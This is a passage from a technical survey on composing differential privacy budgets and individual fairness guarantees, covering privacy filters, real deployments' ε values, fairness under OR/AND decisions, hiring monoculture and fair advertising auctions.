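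Regehr and colleagues prove that filters of this kind can allow adaptive queries without weakening the privacy guarantee, at every budget, only if any two permitted sequences of queries can be ranked, with one at least as revealing as the other under every possible attack. Sequences of Gaussian queries meet this condition because they can be ranked by μ. Sequences of pure ε queries do not, so the pure filter avoids weakening the guarantee only because it uses the sum of the ε values, a cruder measure of privacy loss.

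Tran, Koskela and colleagues independently found the same failure in *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) and showed that it occurs with the noisy random batches used in private machine learning. In their example, a training step is followed either by two moderately revealing steps or by one nearly harmless step and one very revealing step. Practitioners who fix the noise and number of steps before training can still use the accurate Fourier methods, but adding a stopping rule to those methods is not enough if they adjust these settings in response to the training's progress.

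Regehr and colleagues show that the damage is limited for symmetric queries, which are equally revealing whichever of the two databases is the real one. Over k rounds, both ε + 1 and δ grow by a factor of at most the order of log k. They do not know whether this much growth is necessary. They also offer a replacement, the residue filter, which tracks the remaining budget instead of the amount spent. After each query, it sets a new remaining budget small enough that the new budget and the query together stay within the old one.

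Their version for Gaussian budgets admits noticeably more queries than the older filter. With a budget of μ = 1, the older filter admits 63 of the hospital's counts at ε = 0.1 if it is given only their ε. Even if all the counts were chosen in advance, no more than 100 could be guaranteed to stay within the budget. The residue filter approaches that limit as the queries become small relative to the budget. Tran and colleagues propose an approximate filter for private training that beats Rényi accounting when batches are extremely small or include nearly everyone, but they acknowledge that it understates the privacy loss at realistic batch sizes.

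### Using the answers themselves

All of these filters deduct each query's worst-case loss from the budget. The actual loss, calculated from the published answer, is often much smaller, so an accountant could try to return the difference to the budget. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) shows how easily this can fail to protect privacy. One such rule permits the next release if the chance of pushing the actual total loss past ε is at most δ. An analyst repeatedly requests a release that publishes a record with probability one in a million and is otherwise blank. Each blank release adds no loss, so the rule keeps permitting attempts until the record appears, which eventually happens with probability 1.

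Their solution is to decide, before seeing each answer, whether the interaction will continue after it, so the stopping point cannot depend on the latest output. It also caps the number of rounds and keeps their combined failure allowances within δ. They prove that the whole interaction then satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

The number of releases an accountant can permit depends on the information it has. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) compares accountants that have only the rules set before the interaction, those that also have a record of which mechanisms ran, and those that have the requests and answers as well. Each addition can increase the number of permitted releases by an arbitrarily large factor. In one construction, every release has a small chance of causing any privacy loss. An accountant with access to the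 answers can continue until a loss occurs, but one with access only to the mechanisms has to stop much earlier in case a loss has already occurred. These are extreme cases built to prove that such gaps exist, so they do not predict the gain for an ordinary query log.

### Budgets in practice

A stated ε means little without the unit it protects and the period it covers. Three well-known deployments differ in all of these.

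| Deployment | Stated ε | Unit protected | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 US census, redistricting data | 19.61 | One person's record (17.14) and one housing unit's record (2.47) | One data product from one census |
| Apple, emoji use | 4 | One contribution from a device | One day, then renewed |
| VaultGemma language model | 2.0 | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | One training run |

The Census Bureau (2021) settled on a total ε of 19.61 after data users complained about accuracy. Its first four test releases had used 4.0 for persons and 0.5 for housing units, according to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget* (2021). The next release raised the total to 12.2. The final increase multiplied the worst-case factor e^ε by about 1,650. For the person file alone, the factor is about 28 million, enough in principle to turn a one-in-a-million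 suspicion into 97% confidence. Actual attacks may achieve far less, but the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) says it is hard to know how much protection such high values provide.

The census ε also does not measure what certain exact statistics reveal, because the Bureau excluded them from the accounting as a matter of policy (*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, 2022). Nor does it cover later tables from the same census responses, such as the more detailed demographic and housing tables, which have their own budget.

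Apple's system adds noise on each device before sending data to the company, so users do not have to trust Apple with their true data. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives a privacy budget of ε = 4 for emoji, with one contribution a day.

VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a failure allowance of δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10 over 100,000 training steps, calculated by tracking the full privacy loss distribution. They prompted the model with 50-token extracts from about a million training samples and detected no memorised continuations, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested showed some. Training with differential privacy reduced the model's performance to about that of non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

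### Where the accounting fails

A budget that renews every day limits each day's loss but not the total. If a person's favourite emoji stays the same for a month, 30 contributions at ε = 4 have a combined limit of 120. Better accounting helps when ε is 0.1, because positive and negative losses mostly cancel. It barely helps at ε = 4, where a randomized survey answer is true 98% of the time and the average loss is still 3.9 a day. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), by Tang, Korolova and colleagues, found that four types of data together could use a total ε of up to 16 a day. Apple removes device identifiers from the contributions, which makes them harder to link, but the daily ε does not measure that protection.

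A filter must also account for every query. Suppose a hospital, an insurer and a pharmacy with overlapping patients each enforce ε = 1. Under pure differential privacy, the concurrent composition theorem guarantees that a shared patient's total privacy loss is at most 3, even if an analyst uses answers from one institution to choose queries for another. But the three cannot enforce a joint limit of 1 without a shared query log.

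A shared record is easier to keep within one organisation. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (Ponte and Ferecatu, 2026) applies a single firm-wide budget to 78 marketing experiments and gives more of it to the experiments that benefit most. The aim is to limit what outside trackers learn about a visitor's interests from the advertisements and recommendations a website shows.

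Another problem is that their guarantee protects one displayed item at a time. Suppose a site chooses among ten books, picking at random half the time and otherwise showing the favourite of the visitor's segment. The favourite appears with probability 0.55 and each other book with probability 0.05, a ratio of 11, which corresponds to a privacy loss of ln 11, or about 2.4. For a regular customer who sees 20 recommendations, the total privacy loss could reach 48, even if every display meets its limit.

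VaultGemma has the same weakness in its unit of protection. Sinha and colleagues say that the training mixture could include a document up to seven times, and that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. A long document can also extend over several sequences. For someone whose text appears in m sequences, the standard extension to groups gives a limit of mε, with a failure allowance of

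δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((m − 1)ε)).

For seven sequences, this gives ε = 14 and δ ≈ 2 × 10^-5. For 13 sequences, the formula gives a δ above 1, so the published figures give that person no privacy guarantee.

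## Combining several fair decisions about the same person

Differential privacy limits the probability of every output, so an analyst can add up privacy losses without deciding which output matters. Fairness calculations usually require that decision first. For example, a student who applies to five colleges probably cares most about whether at least one accepts her.

### Choosing the outcome that has to be fair

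The relevant outcome might be admission to one particular college. It might also be admission to at least one college, which is the OR of the colleges' decisions, or admission with enough financial aid to attend, which is an AND. For most applicants it is an OR of ANDs, since they want admission and enough aid from at least one college. Dwork and Ilvento think OR fits any task in which one success brings most of the benefit, such as finding a mortgage, a job or a lawyer. Other tasks require more successes. For example, a job-seeker who wants to use one offer to negotiate a better salary elsewhere needs two offers.

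The combined outcome also needs a similarity metric. Choosing one is easy for OR, because all the colleges perform the same task and can share a metric, but it can be hard for AND. Suppose a university admits ten equally qualified students. Two can pay with family money or a private scholarship, and the other eight need help. The aid office is short of funds, so it offers each of the ten a full package with probability 0.3. The admissions and aid offices have each treated all ten alike, yet two students can certainly attend and the other eight can attend only with probability 0.3. Dwork and Ilvento suggest that the metric for attendance should perhaps follow academic qualification more closely than financial background, which would make this result unfair.

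### How a permitted gap grows under OR

Suppose the metric puts Carla and David at a distance D = 0.49, and every college admits Carla with probability 0.5 and David with probability 0.01. Each college satisfies additive fairness, which limits the difference between their chances to D. If both apply to two colleges that decide independently, Carla's chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 and David's is 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02, so the gap grows from 0.49 to 0.73.

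The general calculation is short. Let p and q be two people's chances at each of two identical colleges, with p − q = D. The gap after both applications is

[1 − (1 − p)²] − [1 − (1 − q)²] = (p − q)(2 − p − q) = D(2 − p − q).

This is larger than D whenever p + q is below 1. If the distance between two people is strictly between 0 and 1, a designer can build a fair classifier that uses the whole permitted gap and keeps p + q below 1. Dwork and Ilvento therefore conclude that for any realistic metric, some set of fair classifiers violates OR fairness.

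The excess eventually disappears. If David's chance at each college is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the permitted gap is 0.40, and the results are as follows.

| Applications each | Carla's chance of a place | David's chance of a place | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.190 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.271 | 0.604 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.410 | 0.559 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.570 | 0.427 |
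| 9 | 0.998 | 0.613 | 0.385 |

The gap exceeds its limit for two to eight applications and then shrinks, because Carla's chance cannot rise above 1 while David's keeps rising. Dwork and Ilvento infer that tasks with many repetitions, such as showing advertisements, are unlikely to have this problem unless some people have no chance at all. College applicants are more exposed to it, since they typically apply to perhaps five or ten places. Borrowers may also be unable to apply enough times for the gap to close, because many credit checks can damage their credit score.

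Identical applicants have different chances of a place if they apply a different number of times. If two students each have a 0.3 chance at every college, and one applies once while the other applies five times, their chances of a place are 0.30 and 0.83, although the permitted gap is zero. The student with more applications may have had money for the fees, better advice or more free time, and no college can correct for that by treating its own applicants fairly.

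### When OR stays fair

OR does preserve additive fairness when everyone has at least an even chance in each decision. To see why, work with the chances of rejection. Let Carla's be a₁ and a₂ at two colleges, and David's b₁ and b₂. The gap in their chances of at least one place equals the gap in their chances of two rejections:

|a₁a₂ − b₁b₂| = |(a₁ − b₁)a₂ + b₁(a₂ − b₂)| ≤ D(a₂ + b₁) ≤ D.

The last step holds because a₂ and b₁ are each at most 1/2. Everyone again has at least an even chance under the combined decision, so the same argument applies to a third college and any after it.

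The condition can hold for a group of decisions even if it fails for each one. Suppose two applicants are 0.1 apart and have chances of 0.4 and 0.3 at every college, both below 1/2. Over five colleges, their chances of at least one place are 0.92 and 0.83, which are above 1/2 and only 0.09 apart. Any number of such groups of five can then join the system without breaking the limit. Dwork and Ilvento expect this test to be simpler in practice than a full analysis of every classifier. But it must hold for every applicant, so a single weak candidate with a small chance everywhere makes it fail.

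### Passing every decision

Someone who must pass every decision fails if even one goes against them, so AND behaves like OR with acceptance and rejection swapped. For two identical decisions, the gap is p² − q² = D(p + q), which exceeds D whenever p + q is above 1. High chances of acceptance can therefore push the gap past the permitted limit under AND, whereas they help keep it within the limit under OR. With chances of 0.9 and 0.5, the permitted gap is again 0.40, and the actual gap exceeds it for two to eight decisions.

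After nine decisions, the two people's chances of success are 0.387 and 0.002. The gap has fallen to 0.385, which is within the limit, so additive fairness allows it even though one person is about 200 times as likely to succeed as the other. Mossé points out that additive fairness under AND becomes trivial once the probabilities are small enough, because the difference between two small probabilities is also small.

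AND often combines decisions about different tasks, each with its own metric. Dwork and Ilvento prove that if two people differ under two of these metrics, and the metric for the final outcome allows them no larger gap than either of those does, then some pair of fair components violates the outcome metric when combined. This can happen at a university that wants attendance to depend only on academic merit, if the metrics for admission and aid both distinguish between two students whom the merit metric places close together.

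### The bound that does hold

Despite results like these, fairness does sometimes compose. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) describes fairness under repeated decisions for the same task as degrading gracefully, much as privacy does. The problem it studies arises when people drop out between stages and later treatment depends on who remains.

For independent decisions, the distances add up. If we replace Carla's chances in k decisions with David's one at a time, each replacement changes the probability of any combined result by at most D, because the other decisions are unaffected. After k replacements, the change is at most kD. This argument works for OR, AND and any other rule that turns the k answers into a result. If the decisions have different metrics, the limit is the sum of the separate distances.

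The formula resembles basic composition for privacy, but it stops being useful once k reaches 1/D, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. For Carla and David, whose distance is 0.49, this happens at the third application. Privacy loss has no such maximum, so a total ε of 10 still excludes some ratios of probabilities, although the protection is weak.

The exact worst-case gap is 1 − (1 − D)^k, which occurs under OR when one person has a chance of D in every decision and the other has none. In the earlier example of a hundred decisions with permitted gaps of 0.01, this lowers the limit from 1 to 0.63. The exact limit stays below 1 but approaches it as the number of decisions grows, so it is of little help when there are many.

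Colleges could in principle divide D among a student's applications. To keep a pair of students within 0.1 of each other over ten applications, each college would have to keep their chances within 0.01, a tenth of the difference the metric allows. The colleges would also need to know how many applications each student would make.

The analogy with privacy is limited partly because separate tasks have separate metrics. Dwork and Ilvento add that a differentially private system has one privacy loss, which grows in expectation with each release, whereas the loss of fairness can rise or fall "in idiosyncratic ways", depending on how many decisions there are and how they combine.

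In one of their examples, two people each need exactly one acceptance, and their chances in each decision are 0.05 and 0.10. The gap between their chances of getting exactly one acceptance exceeds the permitted 0.05 from the second application through the eleventh, stays within it from the twelfth through the sixteenth, and exceeds it again at the seventeenth. By then the person with the lower chance in each decision is more likely to get exactly one acceptance, because the other person is more likely to get two or more.

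The additive bound also assumes that each decision does not affect the next. But a first loan can improve a borrower's credit record and make a second loan more likely. Dwork and colleagues caution that graceful degradation does not rule out such feedback loops, which can amplify unfairness without limit.

### Measuring fairness by ratios

Multiplicative fairness has a much stronger guarantee in Mossé's theorem, whose general form is as follows. If decision i keeps the ratio of two people's chances of acceptance within e^dᵢ, and the decisions are independent, then:

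- under AND, the ratio for the whole system stays within e^(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ);
- under OR, it stays within e^d, where d is the largest of the separate distances.

The proof for AND multiplies ratios, just as the proof of basic composition for privacy does, because the chance of passing every decision is the product of the separate chances.

For OR, suppose David's chances at two colleges are x and y, and Carla's are ax and by, where a is at least 1 and at least as large as b. Carla's chance of at least one place is

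ax + by(1 − ax) ≤ ax + ay(1 − ax) = a(x + y − axy) ≤ a(x + y − xy).

The final bracket is David's chance of getting at least one place, so the system's ratio is at most a. The product xy is David's chance of getting into both colleges, and a second acceptance adds nothing under OR. Carla has higher chances, so she loses a larger share of her advantage to double acceptances. Repeating the argument extends the bound to a third college, then a fourth.

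The difference between two people's chances can grow while the ratio shrinks. Suppose two applicants have chances of 0.02 and 0.01 at each of ten colleges, which decide independently. Their chances of at least one place are 0.183 and 0.096. The difference has grown from 0.01 to about 0.087, while the ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.9. An auditor using the additive measure would report a serious failure, while one using the multiplicative measure would report a slight improvement.

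The theorem also applies to the realistic college outcome of receiving both admission and aid from at least one college, which is an OR of ANDs. In the earlier example, two students' chances of receiving both from one college stayed within a factor of 1.8. If every college meets the same limits, their chances of receiving both from at least one college also stay within a factor of 1.8, however many colleges both students apply to. Mossé proves that neither the AND bound nor the OR bound can be lowered in general.

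This guarantee would require selective institutions to control very small probabilities precisely. For example, a college that admits one student with probability 0.02 and has to stay within a factor of 1.2 must admit a comparable student with probability between about 0.017 and 0.024. Additive fairness with D = 0.01 would allow any probability from 0.01 to 0.03.

The guarantee also covers only acceptances. Under OR the chances of rejection multiply, so the ratio between two people's chances can grow without limit. In the earlier table, any one college rejects David with probability 0.9 and Carla with probability 0.5, so he is 1.8 times as likely to be turned down. After eight applications, he is 110 times as likely to have no place. This is why Mossé left rejections out of his definition. Anyone who cares mainly about total exclusion needs to examine the rejection ratio directly.

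Finally, both people must face the same decisions. An applicant with a 0.02 chance at each of ten colleges is about nine times as likely to get a place as an identical applicant who applies to only one.

### When decisions are not independent

All these calculations assume that the decisions about a person are independent, given that person's chances. Suppose two equally qualified applicants each apply to two employers, with a 0.5 chance at each. The first applicant's employers decide independently, so that applicant has a 0.75 chance of at least one offer. The second applicant's employers buy the same score, so they always agree, and that applicant's chance of at least one offer is still 0.5.

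Every employer gave both applicants the same chance, so D is zero. Under the additive bound the gap would be zero, and under Mossé's theorem the ratio would be at most 1, but the actual gap is 0.25 and the ratio is 1.5. Without independence, the additive bound can fail completely. The multiplicative bound under OR can worsen by a factor of up to k, because a person's chance of at least one success can range from their largest single chance to the sum of all k chances.

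If every employer screens applicants with the same score, the formal guarantee still holds, because each person's chance of at least one offer equals their chance of passing that one test, so the gaps and ratios between people's chances do not change. But if each applicant has a 0.5 chance of passing, ten independent decisions leave about one in a thousand without an offer, while one shared decision leaves half without one. Fairness definitions that compare people with each other do not limit this harm.

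Outcome homogenisation means that the same people get the same result from many decision-makers. Its suspected cause is algorithmic monoculture, the use of the same or similar algorithms across a field. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the metric for homogenisation to research from 2022. That research supported the "component sharing hypothesis" that systems built on the same data or underlying models tend to exclude the same individuals.

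### Measurements from hiring

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement from real hiring. It uses 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022 to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by how they play online games. Pymetrics stores a person's results and reuses them for up to 330 days, so different employers' models often score the same gameplay.

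On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If decisions had been independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all four, and fewer than 0.02% of people who applied to ten would have been rejected from all ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. The 4% comes from a small sample of 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, but at every number of applications, the share of people rejected from all of their positions was higher than expected under independence.

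The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 models to simulate applying more widely. Every applicant passed at least 52 models. When the simulation limited applicants to positions related to those they had actually sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the outcomes were independent.

These figures alone do not show how much of the excess came from shared algorithms. If half of all applicants passed any test with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and test results were independent given these probabilities, about 17% of applicants would fail all ten of ten tests. If everyone had a probability of 0.5, only 0.1% would. Persistent differences between people can therefore lead to some being rejected everywhere, even when the independence condition in Mossé's theorem holds. Bommasani and colleagues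 acknowledge that they have no outside measure of applicant quality.

In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was close to what would be expected if the companies decided independently. But the researchers made the applications equally appealing apart from the traits under study, so they varied much less in quality than real applications do. The clearest evidence of direct dependence between employers' decisions is that 42 of the pymetrics models served more than one employer. Anyone who applied to two employers using the same model received the same score from both, although very few applicants in the data did so.

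Using different suppliers does not guarantee independence either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

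The same researchers had 20 language models rank real résumés for simulated employers, and each employer interviewed the top quarter. When 20 employers chose models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, 0.3% would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so this comparison also mixes errors the models share with real differences between applicants.

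Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, examined where the agreement comes from by testing ten open models before and after post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They gave each model pairs of candidate profiles for jobs in 76 occupations and asked which candidate to call for interview. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models favoured the rival profile most of the time. If the models were independent and equally likely to favour either profile, the exclusion rate would be about 1%. It was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

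Most of the increase seems to reflect better judgement. After post-training, the candidates' skills, degrees and job titles explained more of the models' choices, and the models agreed more because they picked the same stronger candidates. But eight of the ten models also shifted against older applicants. In the post-trained models, exclusion averaged 20.1% for candidates over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones. It ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, gender and age. Bone and colleagues conclude that auditing each model separately is not enough, because one model's bias matters more when the others share it.

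Adding randomness may not be a sufficient remedy. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested it in groups of AI agents that evaluated job candidates under a central coordinator. Demographic disparities persisted even after the researchers removed the biased agent, and neither random sampling nor mixing different models eliminated the risk.

### Does a shared model leave more people without jobs?

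High rejection rates at screening do not necessarily leave more people unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion. If there are 30 jobs for 60 people and employers fill every job, 30 people will be left out whether or not the employers share a model. A candidate with several offers can accept only one, so the other employers move down their lists.

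Kim and colleagues simulated a market of this size. When all employers used the same language model instead of different ones, the people they hired were more likely to get the jobs they preferred, because the same candidates received several offers and could choose. Employers did worse, since the candidates whom human raters scored highest were less likely to find a job.

A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When employers' preferences were random and independent, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when employers shared a model. Correlated decisions can therefore reduce the unfairness caused by unequal numbers of applications, though by making each extra application less useful.

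## Sharing one slot between competing fair systems

A web page may have room for only one advertisement, and pupils must choose between free breakfast and an exam preparation class if their school holds both at the same time. Dwork and Ilvento call this kind of competition between tasks task-competitive composition. Each task has its own classifier, which accepts or rejects each person. If only one classifier accepts a person, its task gets the slot. If several do, a tie-breaking rule picks one of their tasks. The rule may be random, and it may differ from person to person, as in an auction where one advertiser outbids another for some users but not others.

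The system satisfies multiple-task fairness if, for every task, any two people's chances of receiving that task's outcome after the competition differ by no more than that task's metric allows.

### Why priority creates a gap

Erin and Fay are in the same position as Ana and Beth, the job candidates in the earlier advertising example. Erin and Fay are equally suited to a job, and the jobs advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.8. A grocer, which wins the slot whenever both advertisers bid, bids for Erin with probability 0.1 and, fairly by its own metric, for Fay with probability 0.6. Erin sees the job advertisement with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and Fay sees it with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The job metric allows no gap between them, but the actual gap is 0.40.

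Dwork and Ilvento proved that this can happen with almost any pair of tasks. Their theorem requires only that, under each metric, some pair of people be at a distance strictly between 0 and 1. Some pair of fair classifiers will then violate multiple-task fairness, whatever the tie-breaking rule.

The proof is simplest when one task wins every tie. Let the grocer bid for two people u and v with probabilities g_u and g_v, and the jobs advertiser with probabilities j_u and j_v. The gap in their chances of seeing the job advertisement is

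(1 − g_u)j_u − (1 − g_v)j_v = (j_u − j_v) + (g_v j_v − g_u j_u).

If u and v are identical as job candidates, then j_u = j_v = j, and the gap is j(g_v − g_u). The gap is zero only if the jobs advertiser never bids or the grocer treats the two people alike, which the grocer's metric does not require.

Now suppose the job metric allows some gap, and the jobs advertiser uses all of it in favour of u. The gap in the final chances of seeing the job ad exceeds the limit whenever g_v/g_u is larger than j_u/j_v. A fair grocer can reach any such ratio, because dividing both of its probabilities by the same number keeps the ratio and shrinks the difference. For example, if the jobs advertiser bids on u and v with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, and the grocer with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, the final chances are 0.72 and 0.56. That gap is 0.16, but the job metric allows only 0.10.

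As with Ana and Beth, a difference that one task's metric permits affects another task's outcome, and an employer could exploit this. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer that wants to hire mostly men for a technical role. It heavily advertises a single opening in team management, for which more women qualify, so that women see that advertisement instead of the technical one.

### How large the gap can get

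The gap between two people's chances of seeing the job advertisement is limited if the tie-breaking rule ignores who the person is. Suppose the two advertisers bid independently and the job advertisement wins any tie with the same probability b for everyone. A person's chance of seeing it is then j × (1 − (1 − b)g). Replacing one person's j with the other's changes this by at most the job distance, and replacing g changes it by at most (1 − b) times the grocery distance, so the gap is at most the sum of the two distances. For Erin and Fay, this limit is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. If a coin decides ties, their chances are 0.76 and 0.56, a gap of only 0.20.

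Any other rule that uses only the two yes-or-no bids obeys the same limit, because it only post-processes those bids. The guarantee weakens gradually, but it is of little use to a regulator of job advertising, because the limit depends on how differently grocers may treat people, and each further competitor adds its own metric to the sum.

The limit no longer applies when the rule depends on the person, as it did when the website settled ties differently for Ana and Beth, and only Beth saw the job advertisement. That rule used information about the two women that was not in the bids, so it was not post-processing.

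Real auctions work this way, because bid amounts vary with the user and an audit of yes-or-no decisions ignores them. Auditing the amounts by total variation distance would not help either, because an advertiser that always offers $1.00 for one user and $1.01 for another would produce two distributions at distance 1, the largest possible.

### Drawing the task first

Dwork and Ilvento's repair, RandomizeThenClassify, removes the competition:

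1. Fix a probability for each task, the same for every person.
2. When a person arrives, draw one task at random using those probabilities.
3. Run only that task's classifier. If it says yes, the person gets that outcome, and if it says no, the slot stays empty.

If the system draws a task with probability q, and the task's classifier accepts u and v with probabilities p_u and p_v, then the gap between their final probabilities is q|p_u − p_v|. Because q is at most 1, this is no larger than the classifier's own gap. If the system draws each of the two tasks with probability 0.5, Erin and Fay each see the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

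A platform can run this procedure without knowing any metric, and the advertisers need not coordinate or retrain their classifiers. However, RandomizeThenClassify shows fewer advertisements than the original system, averaging 1.15 instead of 1.74 over one visit from each woman. With ten equally weighted tasks, each would keep only a tenth of the placements it would have had alone.

Offering the empty slot to the other advertiser would recover the lost placements but bring back the unfairness. Erin would see the job advertisement with probability 0.76 and Fay with probability 0.56, as when a coin decides ties.

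Dwork and Ilvento also give a method that changes only the lower bidder's behavior. The grocer leaves Erin's slot free with probability 0.9 and Fay's with probability 0.4. The jobs advertiser can offset this by skipping Erin five times in nine when her slot is free, which lowers her chance of seeing the jobs ad to Fay's.

| Method | Erin sees job ad | Fay sees job ad | Ads shown over two visits |
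|---|---|---|---|
| Grocer wins ties | 0.72 | 0.32 | 1.74 |
| Coin decides ties | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.74 |
| RandomizeThenClassify | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| Jobs advertiser compensates | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.34 |

Compensating fills more slots, but Fay gains nothing from it and Erin loses more than half her chance. The jobs advertiser would also need to know how often the grocer claims each user. If the grocer always claimed even one person, equal treatment would mean showing the job advertisement to nobody.

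Dividing a fairness budget between the advertisers, as one would divide a privacy budget, works poorly. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the budget for each pair of people would have to be the smaller of their distances under the two advertisers' metrics. Erin and Fay are identical as job candidates, so their budget would be zero and the grocer would have to treat them identically too.

### Auctions that do not magnify small differences

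Platforms are unlikely to leave slots empty, so other researchers have looked for fair auctions that always fill them. Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, compare bids by their ratio. If every advertiser's bids for two users are within a factor λ of each other, the users' chances of seeing any advertisement may differ by at most f(λ), where f is a function fixed in advance. They call this property value stability. An outside auditor can check that bids are fair, and the auction needs no access to the similarity metric.

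The usual rule, that the highest bid wins, is not value-stable. Suppose employer A bids $1.01 for one user and $1.00 for another, while employer B does the reverse. The first user always sees A's job and the second always sees B's, although each employer's bids differ by only 1%.

*Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2019) gives a simple alternative, which is to show each advertisement with probability proportional to its bid. The first user then sees A's job with probability 0.502 and the second with probability 0.498. But many low bids can crowd out a high one. If one advertiser bids $1 and a hundred others bid $0.10 each, the high bidder wins only one time in eleven, and the average winning bid is about $0.18.

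Chawla and Jagadeesan's own design, inverse proportional allocation, starts by giving every advertisement a probability of 1, then takes probability away, faster from low bids than from high ones, until the total is 1. In its standard setting, the $1 bidder in this example wins 90% of the time and the average winning bid is $0.91. The average never falls below three-quarters of the highest bid, however many advertisers compete. For bids within 10% of each other, the two users' chances differ by at most 0.17. The proportional rule has a stricter limit of 0.05, so the better matches come with somewhat weaker fairness.

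The same paper tested the designs on Yahoo search auctions from 2002 and 2003, using search keywords in place of users. Under the highest-bid rule, at least 30% of similar keyword pairs had completely different winners. Inverse proportional allocation kept over 90% of the total bid value across a wide range of settings. A later paper, *Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (2022), extended both designs to pages with several slots.

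None of this helps Fay, because the guarantee applies only when every advertiser bids similarly for similar users. Suppose the jobs advertiser values both women at $1, while the grocer values Erin at $0.25 and Fay at $4. The proportional rule shows the job advertisement to Erin with probability 0.8 and to Fay with probability 0.2.

Even when every advertiser uses the same metric, small gaps can add up. If one user's probability of seeing each of ten high-paying job ads is 0.03 lower than another's, their probability of seeing any high-paying job ad is 0.3 lower. The proportional rule limits this gap for every set of advertisements, but inverse proportional allocation does not always limit it.

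### When fairness for every task costs too much

Chawla and colleagues argue that multiple-task fairness is the wrong goal when advertisements come from very different categories. In a simple example, nine users each suit a different one of nine categories, and a tenth suits all nine. The tenth user has one slot, so her chances of seeing each category add up to at most 1. Under multiple-task fairness, each specialist can see their own category no more often than she does, because the two users are identical within it. The nine specialists' chances of seeing their own categories therefore add up to at most 1 as well. Ten page views produce at most two relevant advertisements on average, when ten were possible. RandomizeThenClassify with equal draws achieves exactly two, so its losses in this example come from the definition of fairness rather than the algorithm.

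Their alternative lets each user name the categories they care about and guarantees that nobody else sees more advertisements from those categories, taken together, than that user does. Within each category, similar users must still see a similar mix. If users name only categories that interest them, the auction can give the slot to the highest bidder among those categories and still meet this guarantee.

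This guarantee does not ensure equal access to jobs. If Erin names jobs and Fay names both jobs and groceries, the system may show Erin only jobs and Fay mostly groceries. Chawla and colleagues regard this as respecting Fay's preferences. A regulator concerned with employment might disagree, particularly if Fay did not realise that naming groceries would mean seeing fewer jobs.

### Evidence from real advertising

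The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), in which Lambrecht and Tucker ran a Facebook advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries. They targeted all adults and initially bid at most $0.20 per click. Over 20% more men than women saw the advertisement, and the difference was largest among people in their prime career years.

They then tested several explanations for the gap. Women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it, so the algorithm had not simply learned that women were uninterested. A shortage of women on the platform did not explain the gap either, and the gap was unrelated to national measures of women's education, employment or equality. But separate price data showed that advertisers pay more to reach women, with the largest premium in the age group where the gap was widest. An online retailer's records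 suggested a reason, since women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to buy.

This supports competition as the cause but doesn't prove it. Lambrecht and Tucker did not randomise delivery and could not see the rival bids in the auctions they lost. They still had more evidence about the cause than Datta and colleagues, who found in 2015 that women were less likely to see advertisements for an executive coaching service. Datta and colleagues could not identify a cause because they had "limited visibility into the ad ecosystem".

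Competition is only one of several causes of skewed ad delivery. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) also lists the platform's predictions of who will find an advertisement relevant and real differences in how often groups respond. In one earlier audit it cites, Facebook showed bodybuilding advertisements to an audience that was over 80% men. Fairer tie-breaking would not correct a biased prediction of relevance.

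Corpus and Koenecke studied Google Search advertisements for a US state agency that helps small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but between April and November 2024 delivery consistently favoured users Google labelled male. In early 2025 the researchers split the budget into separate campaigns and included a way to reach users whose gender Google had not inferred. The skew fell, and this approach cost less than finer demographic targeting would have.

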